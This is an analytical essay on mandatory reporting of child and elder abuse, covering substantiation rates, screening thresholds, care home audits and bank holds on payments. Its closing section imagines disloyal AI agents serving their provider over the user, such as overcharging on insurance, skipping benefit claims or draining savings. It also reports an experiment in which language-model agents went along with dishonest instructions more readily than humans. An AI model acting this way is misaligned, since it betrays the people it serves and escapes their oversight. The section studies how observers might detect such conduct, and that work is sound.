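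Reports from mandated reporters are much more likely to be substantiated than reports from other people. *Examining the evidence* (2013) linked California's child protection and birth records for 59,413 children born in 2002 whom agencies investigated before their fifth birthday. Investigators substantiated 26 per cent of the cases. After adjusting for characteristics of the child and family, a report from a mandated reporter was 2.5 times as likely to be substantiated as one from anybody else. If mandated reporters made about 70 per cent of these reports, roughly their national share, investigators would have substantiated around 32 per cent of their reports and 13 per cent of the others.

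Confirmation rates also differed widely among professions. Investigators confirmed reports from police officers, medical staff and workers in public agencies more often than those from other mandated reporters. They were 6.3 times as likely to confirm physical abuse when police reported it as when a nonmandated reporter did.

These differences partly reflect how much proof reporters have, so they don't reliably show how often each group is right. A police officer may have photographs and a witness statement, while a neighbour has heard screaming through a wall, and both may be right about the child. An investigator may also be readier to believe an officer, and would then confirm more of the officer's reports even if both were equally accurate. The pattern isn't universal. In Victoria, investigators confirmed nearly the same share of reports from mandated reporters as from everyone else.

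American federal data also do not show how many of the rejected referrals came from professionals, because states report who made a referral only if it passes screening. Professionals made 71 per cent of the accepted reports in 2023. The gap matters for proposals to retrain them. *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise* (Vivrette, 2025) notes that since 2022 agencies have screened out more referrals than they accepted, and suggests that professionals may need more training on when to call.

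Banning anonymous reports is an obvious way to try to reduce unfounded ones. Texas and Arkansas did so shortly before fiscal 2024, and referrals then fell by 6 per cent in Texas and 10 per cent in Arkansas. Together the two states had about 22,500 fewer referrals, while the national total barely changed, falling by 15,000. The bans probably caused much of the drop in the two states, but the totals do not show whether the missing reports would have come from spiteful callers or from frightened neighbours who had seen something real. Child Welfare Monitor maintains that anonymous reports save children's lives.

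### A lower threshold with the same number of investigators

Even a careful observer will make many mistaken reports if few of the children she sees are maltreated. In a hypothetical district, 200 of 10,000 children are maltreated. A strict rule, under which observers report only strong suspicions, catches 60 per cent of the maltreated children and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. A loose rule, under which they also report weaker signs, catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 12 per cent. The agency can investigate 400 reports.

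| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about maltreated children | 120 | 160 |
| Reports about other children | 490 | 1,176 |
| All reports | 610 | 1,336 |
| Precision | 20% | 12% |
| Real cases among 400 reports chosen at random | 79 | 48 |

The loose rule brings 40 more maltreated children to the agency's attention, but the agency finds 31 fewer. The reason is that it needs another 726 reports to bring in those 40 children, and it has no more investigators to go through them. (The example assumes that investigators recognise every real case they look into, which is generous.)

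More funding would remove the problem. With about 1,000 investigations, investigators would find 120 cases under the loose rule, which is the most they could ever find under the strict rule. With more investigations, they would find more. A legislature that lowers the threshold without paying for the extra investigations may protect fewer children than before.

Agencies prioritize reports rather than choosing them at random. A screener can mark as urgent the reports most likely to concern real harm, and investigators can take those first. The next table shows how many real cases 400 investigations would then find. In each row, the screener marks a certain share of the true reports as urgent and, unavoidably, some of the unfounded ones.

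| True reports marked urgent | Unfounded reports marked urgent | Cases found, strict rule | Cases found, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Chosen at random | 79 | 48 |
| 60% | 40% | 91 | 68 |
| 70% | 30% | 100 | 96 |
| 80% | 20% | 108 | 129 |
| 100% | 0% | 120 | 160 |

With poor screening, the strict rule does much better. At 70 and 30 per cent the two rules do about equally well, and with better screening the loose rule does better. The right threshold for a teacher therefore depends on how well the agency screens her reports. Critics and defenders could both be right if they have watched hotlines of different quality.

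The table probably overstates how many cases the loose rule would find, because the 40 extra true reports rest on weaker signs and a screener may overlook them. But even if she marked only half of them as urgent, the loose rule would find about 118 cases in the 80 per cent row, compared with 108 under the strict rule.

It is unclear how well screening works in practice, because agencies seldom learn what happened to the children they screened out. Several states have introduced structured decision tools or a single statewide intake office, and say that decisions have become more consistent. But decisions can be consistent without being accurate, as they would be if a screener rejected every call. Until July 2023, Nebraska had to accept all reports from medical professionals about children aged five or under. The Californian results partly support such a rule, since investigators there confirmed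 reports from medical professionals relatively often, but the results do not show that most of those reports were right. Ranking reports by profession alone would be riskier, because a childcare worker may be the only outsider who sees a particular toddler, and her report would be ranked last.

### The crying-wolf model

Penalties for failing to report can make it harder to tell well-founded reports from unfounded ones. The economist Előd Takáts modeled this in "A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'" (2007), a paper about money laundering. Governments require banks to report suspicious transactions and fine them for failing to report ones that later turn out to be criminal. In Takáts's model, higher fines make banks more vigilant only up to a point, after which banks report transactions they hardly suspect at all.

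A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let π be the probability, in the bank's view, that a transaction is criminal, and q the chance that the authorities later discover a crime it failed to report. The fine is F, and each report costs the bank c. The bank will report whenever

π × q × F > c, or π > c/(qF)

If a report costs $50, the chance of discovery is 10 per cent and the fine is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction that it considers at least 5 per cent likely to be criminal. A fine of $100,000 lowers that threshold to 0.5 per cent. If the fine is high enough, the bank might as well report every transaction. The agency then learns nothing from the reports, and the bank has no reason to look closely at any transaction. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that the bank pays for some of the work it creates.

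A good-faith reporter of child abuse has a similar incentive. The law protects her if she is wrong, and the family and the agency bear most of the burden. Some American trends also look like crying wolf. The share of referrals that agencies accepted fell from 57.6 per cent in 2017 to 47.1 per cent in 2024. Over a longer period, *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) finds that reports have increased, while confirmed cases of sexual abuse have fallen by 70 per cent and those of physical abuse by 63 per cent since 1993.

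Those trends have other possible explanations. Agencies have changed their screening rules, and some states have made maltreatment harder to confirm. Abuse may also have become less common. Finkelhor and colleagues say that experts do not agree on the cause, but they point out that homicides of young children have declined, according to separate records that do not depend on what teachers report.

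The analogy is weakest on the fine. A bank handles huge numbers of transactions and can have software file reports at little cost. A teacher has to write about a child she knows, whose parents she will meet at the school gate. Her c is large, while her expected fine is small or, in some places, zero. This fits the earlier evidence, since researchers found no direct link between American penalties for failing to report and either the number of reports or the chance that a report was confirmed. School staff also notice many harmed children whose cases no agency investigates, the opposite of what we would expect if staff reported everything to be safe.

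Western Australia is a better test than national trends. Confirmed cases rose under its new duty to report, although the model predicts that the extra reports would overwhelm the agency and cause it to find fewer abused children. The share of reports the agency investigated recovered after two years. Reports were less informative on average, but the agency could still use them.

The model may fit institutions better than individual teachers. A hospital that fears a lawsuit or a scandal can order its staff to report every unexplained bruise, and staff then risk little by reporting and a lot by using their judgement. Publicity after a child's death could work like a very large fine for failing to report, because staff fear being blamed for saying nothing. Both are conjectures, but researchers could test them by checking whether hospitals send in weaker reports after such a death. Takáts's fee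 would be a poor remedy in either situation, because it would also deter the hesitant observers whom the duty to report is meant to encourage.

### How many families an agency looks into

About 37 per cent of American children become the subject of an investigation before they turn 18, according to a 2017 estimate by Kim and colleagues cited by CICM, a research centre at Washington University in St. Louis. In 2024 agencies looked into the circumstances of about 4 per cent of children. At that rate, the yearly figures would add up to far more than 37 per cent over 18 years, so many families must go through it more than once.

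Most child welfare investigations end without a finding of maltreatment, but the child may still be placed in foster care. In 2023 agencies placed about 40,000 children in foster care after reports that did not lead to a finding that they were victims, compared with 105,000 confirmed victims placed. Some of the 40,000 may have been siblings of abused children, and others may have been in danger that nobody could prove.

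Defenders reply that the agency still misses more harm than it finds, and CICM itself stresses that maltreatment is underreported. About 32 per cent of Canadian adults recall being maltreated as children, so investigating 37 per cent of children is not obviously unreasonable. This defence would be strong if the children investigated were largely the same ones who were maltreated. The American incidence study suggests they are not, since agencies there investigated only about a third of the children whom the researchers counted as harmed.

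Another reply is that a report can bring help without a finding. CWLA's figures for 2024 show that services went to 583,698 children who were not found to be victims and to 296,738 who were. But there are many more non-victims than victims, and four fifths of non-victims received no services in 2023. Services also include foster care, so a mother who wanted a childcare place but lost custody for a month is counted as having been served.

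### Racial disparities

Black families face these investigations more often. CICM cites an estimate that 53 per cent of Black children are investigated as possible victims before adulthood. The disparity continues in the findings. In 2023, agencies identified 11.9 victims per 1,000 Black children and 13.8 per 1,000 American Indian and Alaska Native children, compared with 7.4 per 1,000 among all children.

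Defenders answer that Black children are more exposed to poverty and its dangers, so an unbiased system would investigate their families more often. Deaths offer a partial check, because people are less likely to overlook a child's death than a bruise. In 2023 Black children died from maltreatment at 2.2 times the rate for all children, while agencies identified them as victims at 1.6 times the overall rate. If prejudice produced the whole disparity in findings, we would not expect a larger disparity in deaths. The comparison is imperfect, because deciding whether maltreatment caused a death may also involve bias.

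Greater need and biased reporting can exist together, however. Teachers could be right that a poor Black pupil is more often at risk and still report her on weaker evidence than they would require for a white pupil. One sign of this would be a lower confirmation rate for reports about Black children than for otherwise similar reports about white children. But investigators may share the teachers' assumptions and confirm the weaker reports, so equal rates would not prove equal treatment. A better test would give professionals written cases that differ only in the child's race.

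### Parents who stay away

Melton and Fong emphasise the harm to families who never become a case, in which a mother hides her troubles from the people who could help. Interviews show convincingly that some mothers do this, but not how many do or how much their children lose as a result.

Suppose that in the invented district the loose rule frightened a quarter of families into avoiding the people who might report them, and the strict rule frightened none. Reports about maltreated children under the loose rule would fall from 160 to 120, so it would catch no more of them than the strict rule. It would still produce 882 unfounded reports, compared with 490. Another 2,450 children with nothing wrong at home would see less of a nurse or doctor. A quarter is a deliberately pessimistic guess, but a much smaller fraction would still cancel a good part of the loose rule's benefit.

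Defenders have two reasonable answers. The therapists whom Drake and Jonson-Reid cited thought that reporting did their relationships with clients more good than harm, though they could judge only from clients who had come to them. And parents who are seriously hurting a child have reason to hide it from voluntary services too, so abolishing the duty to report might do little to bring them in. The main risk of a low threshold for reporting is therefore that struggling mothers who have hurt nobody will be less willing to talk.

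The harm done when parents avoid mandated reporters depends on the child's age. A mother who fears being reported can cancel a nurse's visit, but she must normally send her seven-year-old to school, where a teacher will see him. Avoidance should therefore do the most harm to infants and toddlers, who are also the most likely to die from maltreatment and the least able to tell anyone about it. This is a reason for legislators who want to narrow the duty to report to consider a higher threshold for visiting nurses than for teachers. But a nurse who waits for stronger evidence may be the only professional who sees the baby that month.

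## Dependent adults, care homes and banks

Unlike a baby, an older patient of sound mind may have firm views on whether a nurse should report suspected abuse. American laws mostly require the nurse to report it anyway, then let the patient decide whether to accept any help.

### Which adults count

Every American state has an adult protective services (APS) agency, which investigates reports of abuse, neglect and financial exploitation and offers victims help. Legislators can define a child by age alone, but for adults they have had to combine age and disability. The Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026) counts 35 states that cover adults of any age with a disability. Another 13 cover younger adults with a disability and all older people, starting at 60 or 65. APS therefore covers a healthy woman of 75 in Texas but not in Florida. It covers a man of 40 with an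 intellectual disability in Florida but not in Connecticut, where it serves only older people.

Fourteen states require everyone to report abuse, and others place this duty on particular professions, according to the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*, which has the latest national figures. New York, unusually, has no general duty to report the abuse of older people who live at home. England has no such duty for individuals either, but its Care Act 2014 requires the local council to make enquiries when it has reason to suspect that an adult with care needs is at risk and cannot protect themselves.

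Professionals were a source for 57 per cent of the American investigations, relatives for 14 per cent and the alleged victims for 5 per cent. So adults rarely report their own mistreatment, although many could.

Of the 303,338 people whom APS agencies confirmed as victims in fiscal 2023, 197,956 were neglecting themselves, for example by not eating, washing or seeing a doctor. The substantiation rate was 46 per cent for allegations of self-neglect, but only 21 per cent for physical abuse, 16 per cent for neglect by a carer, 15 per cent for financial exploitation and 14 per cent for sexual abuse. The agencies' overall rate, 35 per cent of the people investigated, is therefore a poor measure of how often they confirm that someone else did harm.

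### When a competent adult refuses help

Suppose the 78-year-old tells her doctor that her grandson takes about $200 from her pension every month. She knows it is wrong, but he is her only visitor. If the doctor has to report this, a caseworker will come to see her, and she can send them away. APS clients may decline services unless a court finds them unable to make sound decisions about their health and safety. In some states the agency may also close the case if the client refuses to let it finish investigating. A parent accused of hurting a child has no comparable power to end the case.

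The autonomy objection is that the doctor should not have made the report at all. The woman told him something in confidence, and now a government agency knows it and her grandson may find out. Her right to refuse services does not undo that. Most people would not think a doctor should have to report the same theft from a competent woman of 40, so a duty that starts at a certain age treats old age as a kind of incapacity. Lawrence Faulkner made this case in a 1982 law review article, calling such duties inappropriate, ineffective and ageist. The duty may also lead the woman to tell her doctor less, like the mothers who hide their troubles from nurses.

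Defenders of the duty answer that the doctor cannot tell whether she is deciding freely. The grandson may have driven her to the appointment and may be sitting beside her, or he may have told her that complaining will put her in a nursing home. A caseworker can try to see her alone and explain what other help she could get. She may still refuse, but she would have a better idea of the alternatives.

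Capacity is also hard for an observer to judge. Someone in the early stages of dementia may understand her finances at some times but not others, and a bank clerk or home help isn't trained to tell the difference. It seems reasonable to let them report a doubt and leave the assessment to someone qualified. This reply justifies a duty to report when there are signs of incapacity, but not whenever someone over 60 is robbed.

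If a care assistant hits one resident, respecting that resident's wish to keep quiet may leave other residents at risk. To balance adults' wishes against the need for protection, a legislature could require reports about adults who seem to lack capacity and about harm in institutions, and require the adult's consent in other cases.

Nationally, agencies closed 6 per cent of clients' cases because of the client's decision, but this does not settle the argument, because the figure may understate how many people object. Someone who resents the visit may find it easier to answer the questions than to argue, and the figure leaves out everybody who stopped confiding in a doctor. The objection seems strongest for self-neglect, which makes up most of the confirmed cases, because there is no abuser who might be forcing the person to refuse.

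### One case in 24

*Under the Radar* (2011), a New York State study by Lifespan of Greater Rochester with Weill Cornell Medical Center and New York City's Department for the Aging, gives the best-known estimate of how much elder abuse stays hidden. Interviewers telephoned more than 4,000 residents aged 60 or over and asked whether anyone had mistreated them. The researchers also asked the agencies that served victims how many cases they had handled in a year.

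Based on the interviews, an estimated 76 in every 1,000 older people had been mistreated within the past year. The agencies knew of 11,432 cases, or about three per 1,000, so roughly one case in 24 had reached any of them. ElderLawAnswers' *Study Finds That Elder Abuse Is More Prevalent Than Previously Thought* reports that the survey rate for financial exploitation was 43.9 times the agencies' rate. The survey rate was about 57 times the agencies' rate for neglect and about 12 times for emotional abuse.

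The two counts do not cover the same people. *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Elder Abuse and Neglect* (2015), which reports what seems to be the same survey, describes a sample of 4,156 cognitively intact people living in the community. Agencies' files include people with dementia. The survey therefore does not directly measure abuse of the people least able to complain, and if they suffer more abuse than others, the true share that agencies know of is even lower than one in 24. But some of what people describe to an interviewer is too mild for an agency to open a file on, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

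New York has no general reporting duty, which also limits what the study can show about such duties. The study's ratio comes from a state that relied mainly on voluntary reports, and a state with a broad duty might do better. But everyone in the survey could discuss their mistreatment by telephone, and hardly any of their cases had reached an agency, so being able to complain evidently does not get most cases reported.

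SIFMA, a trade body for the securities industry, still states in *Protecting Seniors from Financial Exploitation* (2026) that only one case in 44 is ever reported. This appears to be New York's figure for financial exploitation from 15 years earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the matched comparison on that scale.

The national figures allow a rough check. Excluding self-neglect, APS confirmed between 105,000 and 164,000 victims in 2023. The range is wide because one person can suffer several kinds of harm. If about four fifths of these victims were 60 or over, as among all victims, 86,000 to 135,000 were older people. A Florida Senate bill analysis repeats a common estimate that up to 5 million older Americans are abused each year. If the true number is 5 million, APS confirmed about 2 or 3 per cent of them. This does not mean that detection has worsened since 2011, because the New York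 study counted cases known to any agency, confirmed or not, and the 5 million is an upper estimate.

It is even harder to say whether duties to report abuse of adults help. There seems to be no before-and-after study of adults like the one of Western Australia. In 1991 Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, asked state officials what helped most in finding victims. They rated public and professional awareness above reporting laws, but these were only opinions, and they are now 35 years old. Rising totals don't show whether the duties help either, because an increase could come from more abuse, more older people or more willingness to call. Missouri, for example, received 43,208 reports in 2025, about 1,300 more than the year before (Smith, 2026, *Elder abuse reports in Missouri continue to rise*).

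### Witnesses who work for the suspect

Care home residents usually have a potential witness nearby, because aides wash them, turn them in bed and notice new bruises. But the aides work for the home, which may be responsible for the harm, either because another employee caused it or because too few people were on shift. An aide who reports harm may therefore be accusing her employer, or a colleague she has to work with the next night.

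American federal law requires each owner, employee and contractor of a nursing home that receives federal money to report a reasonable suspicion of a crime against a resident to the state and the police, within two hours if there is serious injury and otherwise within a day. The home must separately report alleged abuse and unexplained injuries to the state's inspectors. Adult Protective Services (APS) may have no role. The Administration for Community Living found that APS investigates in at least one kind of care facility in 38 states, but some of these agencies may investigate only relatives, not the home or its staff.

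Usually nobody outside a care home can check whether it has reported an injury. The exception is when a resident goes to hospital, because the hospital writes its own record and sends a bill. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department used such bills to audit nursing homes. Auditors took about 37,600 emergency-room claims from 2016 with diagnoses that could point to abuse or neglect. The claims were for nursing home residents on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. The auditors examined the records behind a sample of the claims and checked whether the homes had told the state.

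About one claim in five, or roughly 7,800 in the year, involved potential abuse or neglect. The homes had failed to report about 84 per cent of those. In the five states where auditors checked, state inspectors had not told the police about 97 per cent of the abuse they had substantiated.

"Potential" includes injuries that nobody could explain, and old people with brittle bones do get hurt without anyone mistreating them. The 84 per cent is therefore a share of incidents that the homes should have reported, not of proven abuse. The auditors also chose diagnoses likely to be suspicious, so the one-in-five figure does not apply to all emergency visits. Even so, an outside inspector needs to hear about unexplained injuries, because otherwise the home alone decides whether an explanation is good enough.

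A companion audit in 2019 looked at Medicare claims in which a doctor had recorded a diagnosis of abuse or neglect, wherever the patient lived. About 30 per cent of the incidents behind those claims had not been reported to the police. A doctor who has already diagnosed abuse has much less doubt to overcome than an aide looking at a bruise, so a comparison with nursing homes cannot fairly show that independent hospital staff report far better.

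Falls are easier to compare, since no one disputes that they happened. In 2025 the inspector general matched hospital claims to the assessments that nursing homes must submit for every resident, and found that the homes had left out 43 per cent of the falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay. Most of these falls may have been no one's fault. But the assessments affect the public ratings that families use to choose a home, so the homes had a reason not to report falls. Carelessness could also explain the omissions.

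Homes for people with intellectual disabilities have had similar audits. A 2018 joint report by the inspector general and two other federal bodies drew on audits in several states. In the worst result, 99 per cent of critical incidents had not reached the authorities as required.

### What happens to staff who report

A home that punishes an employee for reporting a suspected crime can be fined up to $200,000 under the same federal law. Little is known about how often homes retaliate. An aide who loses shifts after a report may never learn the reason, and one who is fired appears in a public record only if she sues. Fear of retaliation is easier to establish, and it can silence people even where no one has been punished. Some of the dental assistants in the Emirates worried about their employer's reaction even though he was not the suspect.

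Protecting reporters from retaliation is not enough if nobody acts on their reports. In 2010 Terry Bryan, a senior nurse at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities, complained to managers about how staff treated the patients. He then contacted the national care regulator. These steps would have satisfied a reporting duty, but the regulator did not follow up. The abuse stopped only after a BBC journalist took a job there and filmed it with a hidden camera. Eleven members of staff were later convicted.

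### Banks as observers

A bank is in almost the opposite position to an aide. Its staff never see bruises, but they see every payment, and they don't work for the grandson who is emptying the account. Software can search for unusual payments, which doesn't depend on an employee's courage.

Banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In 2024, 28 states and the District of Columbia also required financial institutions, or all adults, to report suspected exploitation of older people, according to CUNA Strategic Services' *What Credit Unions Need to Know About New Elder Financial Exploitation Laws* (2024). By March 2025, about half of the states let banks hold a suspicious payment, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Newly Enacted North Carolina Law Seeks to Encourage Proactive Efforts*.

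FinCEN received 155,415 reports of elder financial exploitation between June 2022 and June 2023, or about 13,000 a month. The reports involved about $27 billion, which may include attempted payments that were never completed. The monthly average rose to 15,993 over the next seven months, according to America's Credit Unions. About four fifths of the reports were about scams by strangers. In the rest, the victim knew the thief, who was most often an adult child, according to AMLP Forum's *FinCEN Issues Analysis on Elder Financial Exploitation*.

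More recent figures are patchy. Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, puts elder exploitation at just over 2 per cent of what banks and credit unions reported in 2025, up from the usual 1 per cent or so. If that were a share of reports, it would mean about 44,000, far fewer than FinCEN had counted two years earlier. The percentages are probably shares of the categories ticked, since one report can have several, so they suggest growth but do not give a total.

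These totals also don't measure how much exploitation occurs. Two banks filed a third of the reports in FinCEN's study year, according to NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. Those banks may have more elderly customers, but they may also look harder for exploitation.

A bank can see that a woman has sent her son $6,000, but not whether she offered the money or he threatened her. Thieves also mostly choose methods that avoid dealing with bank staff. Even when a bank files a report with FinCEN, that does not by itself bring the victim help. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, examined a sample of these reports and found that fewer than a third mentioned that the institution had also told a local, state or federal authority such as APS or the police.

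### The power to delay a payment

Reporting alone did little for the victims, because the money was usually gone before anyone investigated. In 2016 an association of state securities regulators therefore proposed a model law that lets brokers and investment advisers delay a suspicious payment for 15 to 25 days while they investigate. It also lets them call a person the client has named as a trusted contact, which privacy law had made difficult. Neither step is required. Thirty states had adopted such provisions by the end of 2020, a few of them before the model law.

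States adopted the law at different times, so *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) compares changes in the monthly number of exploitation reports between states that adopted it and the others, using data from 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption. Afterwards reports fell by about 14 per cent of the average, and the drop grew from 9 per cent after one year to 23 per cent after two.

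Western Australia's legislators had hoped for a rise in reports, and the fall here could also be bad news. Reports could fall without any change in crime, because an adviser who rings a client's daughter and learns that a payment is for a new roof will not file one. Carlin and colleagues therefore used police records to compare financial crimes against people aged 65 or over with those against people aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Crimes against the older group fell by about 4 per cent after one year and 7 per cent after two, and the effect was larger for losses above $700.

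The police figures are smaller and probably the better guide. Other drafts of the paper give different figures for the fall in suspected cases. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) puts it at 4 to 6 per cent, and another version by Carlin and colleagues puts it at 6 to 9 per cent.

The credit card results are another reason for caution. Most of the laws cover only brokers and advisers, who should have little influence over credit cards, and Carlin and colleagues treat credit card cases as a category that the laws should hardly affect. Yet Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the published version, includes credit cards among the products where abuse fell significantly. Thieves may have become more careful in general, or something else may have changed in the same states. The comparison with money transfer businesses is more reassuring, since they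 rarely employ advisers and their reports did not fall.

The study also cannot show that permitting observers to act works better than requiring them to. Carlin and colleagues describe the laws as permissive, with no reward for acting and no punishment for failing to. But some states began to require reports to APS when they adopted the law, and CUNA Strategic Services counts 37 states where brokers and advisers must report. The study does suggest that observers are more useful when they can stop the harm themselves. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that a call to the trusted contact resolves nine cases in ten, with the hold as a last resort.

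The effect was strongest where older people were socially isolated, which is encouraging because isolated people have the fewest other observers. Regulatory actions against advisers did not rise, so there is no sign that advisers abused their new powers. But an adviser who is stealing from a client has no reason to alert her family, so someone else has to watch for those cases.

### Visitors with a right of entry

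The Older Americans Act requires every American state to appoint long-term care ombudsmen, who take up complaints on behalf of care home residents. They have a legal right to enter the homes, talk to residents in private and, with consent, read their records. Many are volunteers, and none works for the homes.

Ombudsmen are limited by how seldom they visit. Before the pandemic, they visited roughly two thirds of nursing homes at least once a quarter, but fewer than a third of assisted living and similar homes. If a sign of harm lasts d days and visits come every T days, at times unrelated to the harm, the chance that a visit falls while the sign is visible is d/T, provided d is shorter than T. A bruise that fades in 14 days has a 15 per cent chance of coinciding with a quarterly visit (14/91). If the ombudsman has time to see only a fifth of the residents, her chance of seeing the bruise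 falls to 3 per cent. A deep pressure sore that lasts three months will almost certainly still be there when she arrives, so quarterly visits are much better at detecting slow neglect than occasional violence.

An ombudsman may be unable to report the abuse she finds, because federal rules generally forbid her to reveal a resident's identity without the resident's consent, even in states where everyone else must report abuse. There are narrow exceptions, for example when a resident cannot consent and has nobody suitable to do so for her. The rule protects the autonomy that mandatory reporting is criticized for overriding, because a resident can speak to the ombudsman without setting off an investigation. But the ombudsman may know about abuse and be unable to report it while she tries to persuade the victim to consent.

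Independent advocates see fewer people but know them better. In England, an independent mental capacity advocate supports someone who lacks capacity and has no suitable friend or relative when others are deciding on, say, serious medical treatment or a move into a care home. The advocate may meet the person in private and examine relevant records. Her involvement usually ends with the decision, so she may never see the home where the person goes to live. American protection and advocacy organisations can enter institutions for people with disabilities and investigate suspected abuse, but they too cover many institutions with few staff.

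| Observer | What she can see | How often | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home aide | Daily care, new injuries, colleagues' behaviour | Every shift | The home |
| Emergency doctor | Injuries and general condition | Only when the home sends the resident | The hospital |
| Bank employee | Payments, but rarely the reasons for them | Whenever money moves | The bank |
| Ombudsman | The home, residents in private, records with consent | Often quarterly or less | A public programme, or none if she is a volunteer |
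| Independent advocate | One person in private, and relevant records | While a decision is pending | An advocacy organisation |

Care home staff see the most, but their jobs depend on the home. Outsiders may seldom take part in APS cases. In APS records, the agencies coordinated with an ombudsman programme for 1.7 per cent of clients and with an advocacy programme for 0.2 per cent, although for over half of clients the records do not show whether the agencies worked with anyone. More frequent visits would help. Even a weekly visitor does not see what happens at night, but she can give the night aide someone to tell who does not answer to the manager.

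## Could people around the beneficiary watch an AI agent?

An AI agent that manages an old woman's money does part of a human carer's job, and if she has dementia, she can't judge how well the agent does it. Her daughter, home carer, doctor or bank might notice if the agent serves somebody else's interests, and a teacher might notice the same about software that a pupil relies on. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would. The best available evidence is the record of human carers, one laboratory experiment on a related question, and the harms that people have already linked to chatbots.

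*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of a disloyal agent. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act only for the benefit of the person they represent, and could be penalized. Software can't be penalized, so anyone who reports a disloyal AI agent is in effect reporting its provider. Even a competent user might never learn about the cheaper offer.

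### Hopes and doubts

People around the beneficiary may be able to watch an AI agent because they don't have to understand the software to notice harm. A daughter who finds her mother's heating cut off knows that something has gone wrong. Unlike a care home aide, she doesn't work for the suspect, so she can't lose her job by complaining. An agent can also log everything it does, whereas nobody has such a log for a human carer. Because a provider runs the same agent for many people, one good report could protect thousands of them.

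Relatives may not notice or report harm done by an agent. The daughter probably installed it so that she could stop checking the bills. Most of its work happens in accounts and online forms, where harm leaves no visible sign such as a bruise. If it also handles the post and writes the monthly summary, she can judge it only by what it reports. She may also depend on it, because someone else would have to do the paperwork if the provider ended the service. That would give her a reason to keep quiet, similar to that of an abused resident who relies on her carer.

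### An agent for a woman with dementia

How much these doubts matter depends on the kind of harm. Ruth, a hypothetical 81-year-old with dementia, lives at home. Her AI agent pays her bills, renews her three insurance policies and files her benefit claims. Her daughter visits every other Sunday, a home carer comes each morning, and Ruth sees her doctor every few months.

A disloyal agent could move her $15,000 of savings to an outside account. It could renew each policy with a partner firm at 8 per cent above the market price, which would cost her an extra $240 a year on $3,000 of cover. Or it could never claim a $300 monthly benefit to which she is entitled, because claims take the provider time and earn it nothing.

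| Observer | Savings emptied | Insurance 8% too dear | Benefit never claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | A balance near zero, if she looks | A renewal letter with a plausible price | Nothing, unless she knows the benefit exists |
| Home carer | An unpaid bill or an empty fridge | Nothing | Nothing |
| Doctor | Perhaps weight loss or missed medicines, weeks later | Nothing | An illness that would qualify Ruth, but not whether anyone has claimed |
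| Bank | Large transfers to a new recipient | Ordinary payments to an insurer | No incoming payment, as with any customer who isn't entitled to one |

The theft gets furthest along the reporting chain because it leaves a sign that the bank may see the same day. But the home carer has been alone with Ruth every morning, and most people will probably suspect her, a relative or a telephone scam before the software. A report that $15,000 has vanished should pass screening easily. The investigator must then find out who ordered the transfers and why. The bank can show that they came through the agent with valid authorisation, but the reason is in the provider's records, so the investigator has to ask the provider, itself a suspect, for the evidence. Protecting Ruth is simpler, because the bank can cut off the agent's access before anyone reaches a finding.

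The dear insurance shows only in comparison with other offers, and a single comparison proves little. Insurers price the same house differently. Suppose an honest agent pays the market price on average, but individual renewals vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. About 21 per cent of honest renewals will then be at least 8 per cent too dear, compared with half of the disloyal agent's. If one agent in 20 is disloyal in this way and families complain about every renewal that is at least 8 per cent too dear, the precision of their complaints is

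(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.21) ≈ 11%

Ruth's daughter could wait for more evidence, but an average excess of 8 per cent would not reach two standard deviations until the seventh renewal, in the third year, because the average of n renewals has a standard deviation of 10/√n per cent.

An office that received everybody's complaints would do far better. Customers of the disloyal provider would complain about 50 of every 100 renewals and other customers about 21, so the provider would soon stand out even though most single complaints are unfounded. Child protection agencies can seldom compare complaints this way, because each family is a separate case. But the comparison works only if families obtain quotes from other providers, and few will bother over $20 a month. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* cites a real rental pricing algorithm that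 engaged in unlawful price fixing. A tenant who looked only at her own rent could not have detected it.

The unclaimed benefit leaves no sign that would prompt anyone to report it. After 50 months it will have cost Ruth as much as the theft. More observers would barely help, because each has so little chance of noticing that even ten would almost certainly miss it. The most likely exception is a welfare adviser or nurse who knows the rules and happens to ask what Ruth receives.

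Even then, the adviser could not tell disloyalty from incompetence. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, apparently without serving anyone's interests. Ruth needs the money whether her agent was disloyal or incompetent, so an observer should be able to report the missing claim without having to say why it is missing. Reporting laws already allow a teacher to report a bruise without knowing who caused it.

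### An experiment with paid whistleblowing

In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the question of whether observers who see misconduct will act on it when it goes through an AI. Earlier experiments had suggested that people are more likely to ask for profitable cheating when they delegate to an AI, and that AI agents are more likely than human ones to comply. One proposed explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and feel less dishonest when they delegate the cheating to a machine.

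In the new experiment, participants could profit from false reports of die rolls, and inaccurate reports could cost a charity money. Six hundred people, the principals, each told a human or an AI agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy. The AI agents were three large language models. The charity lost more money when principals delegated to AI agents than to humans.

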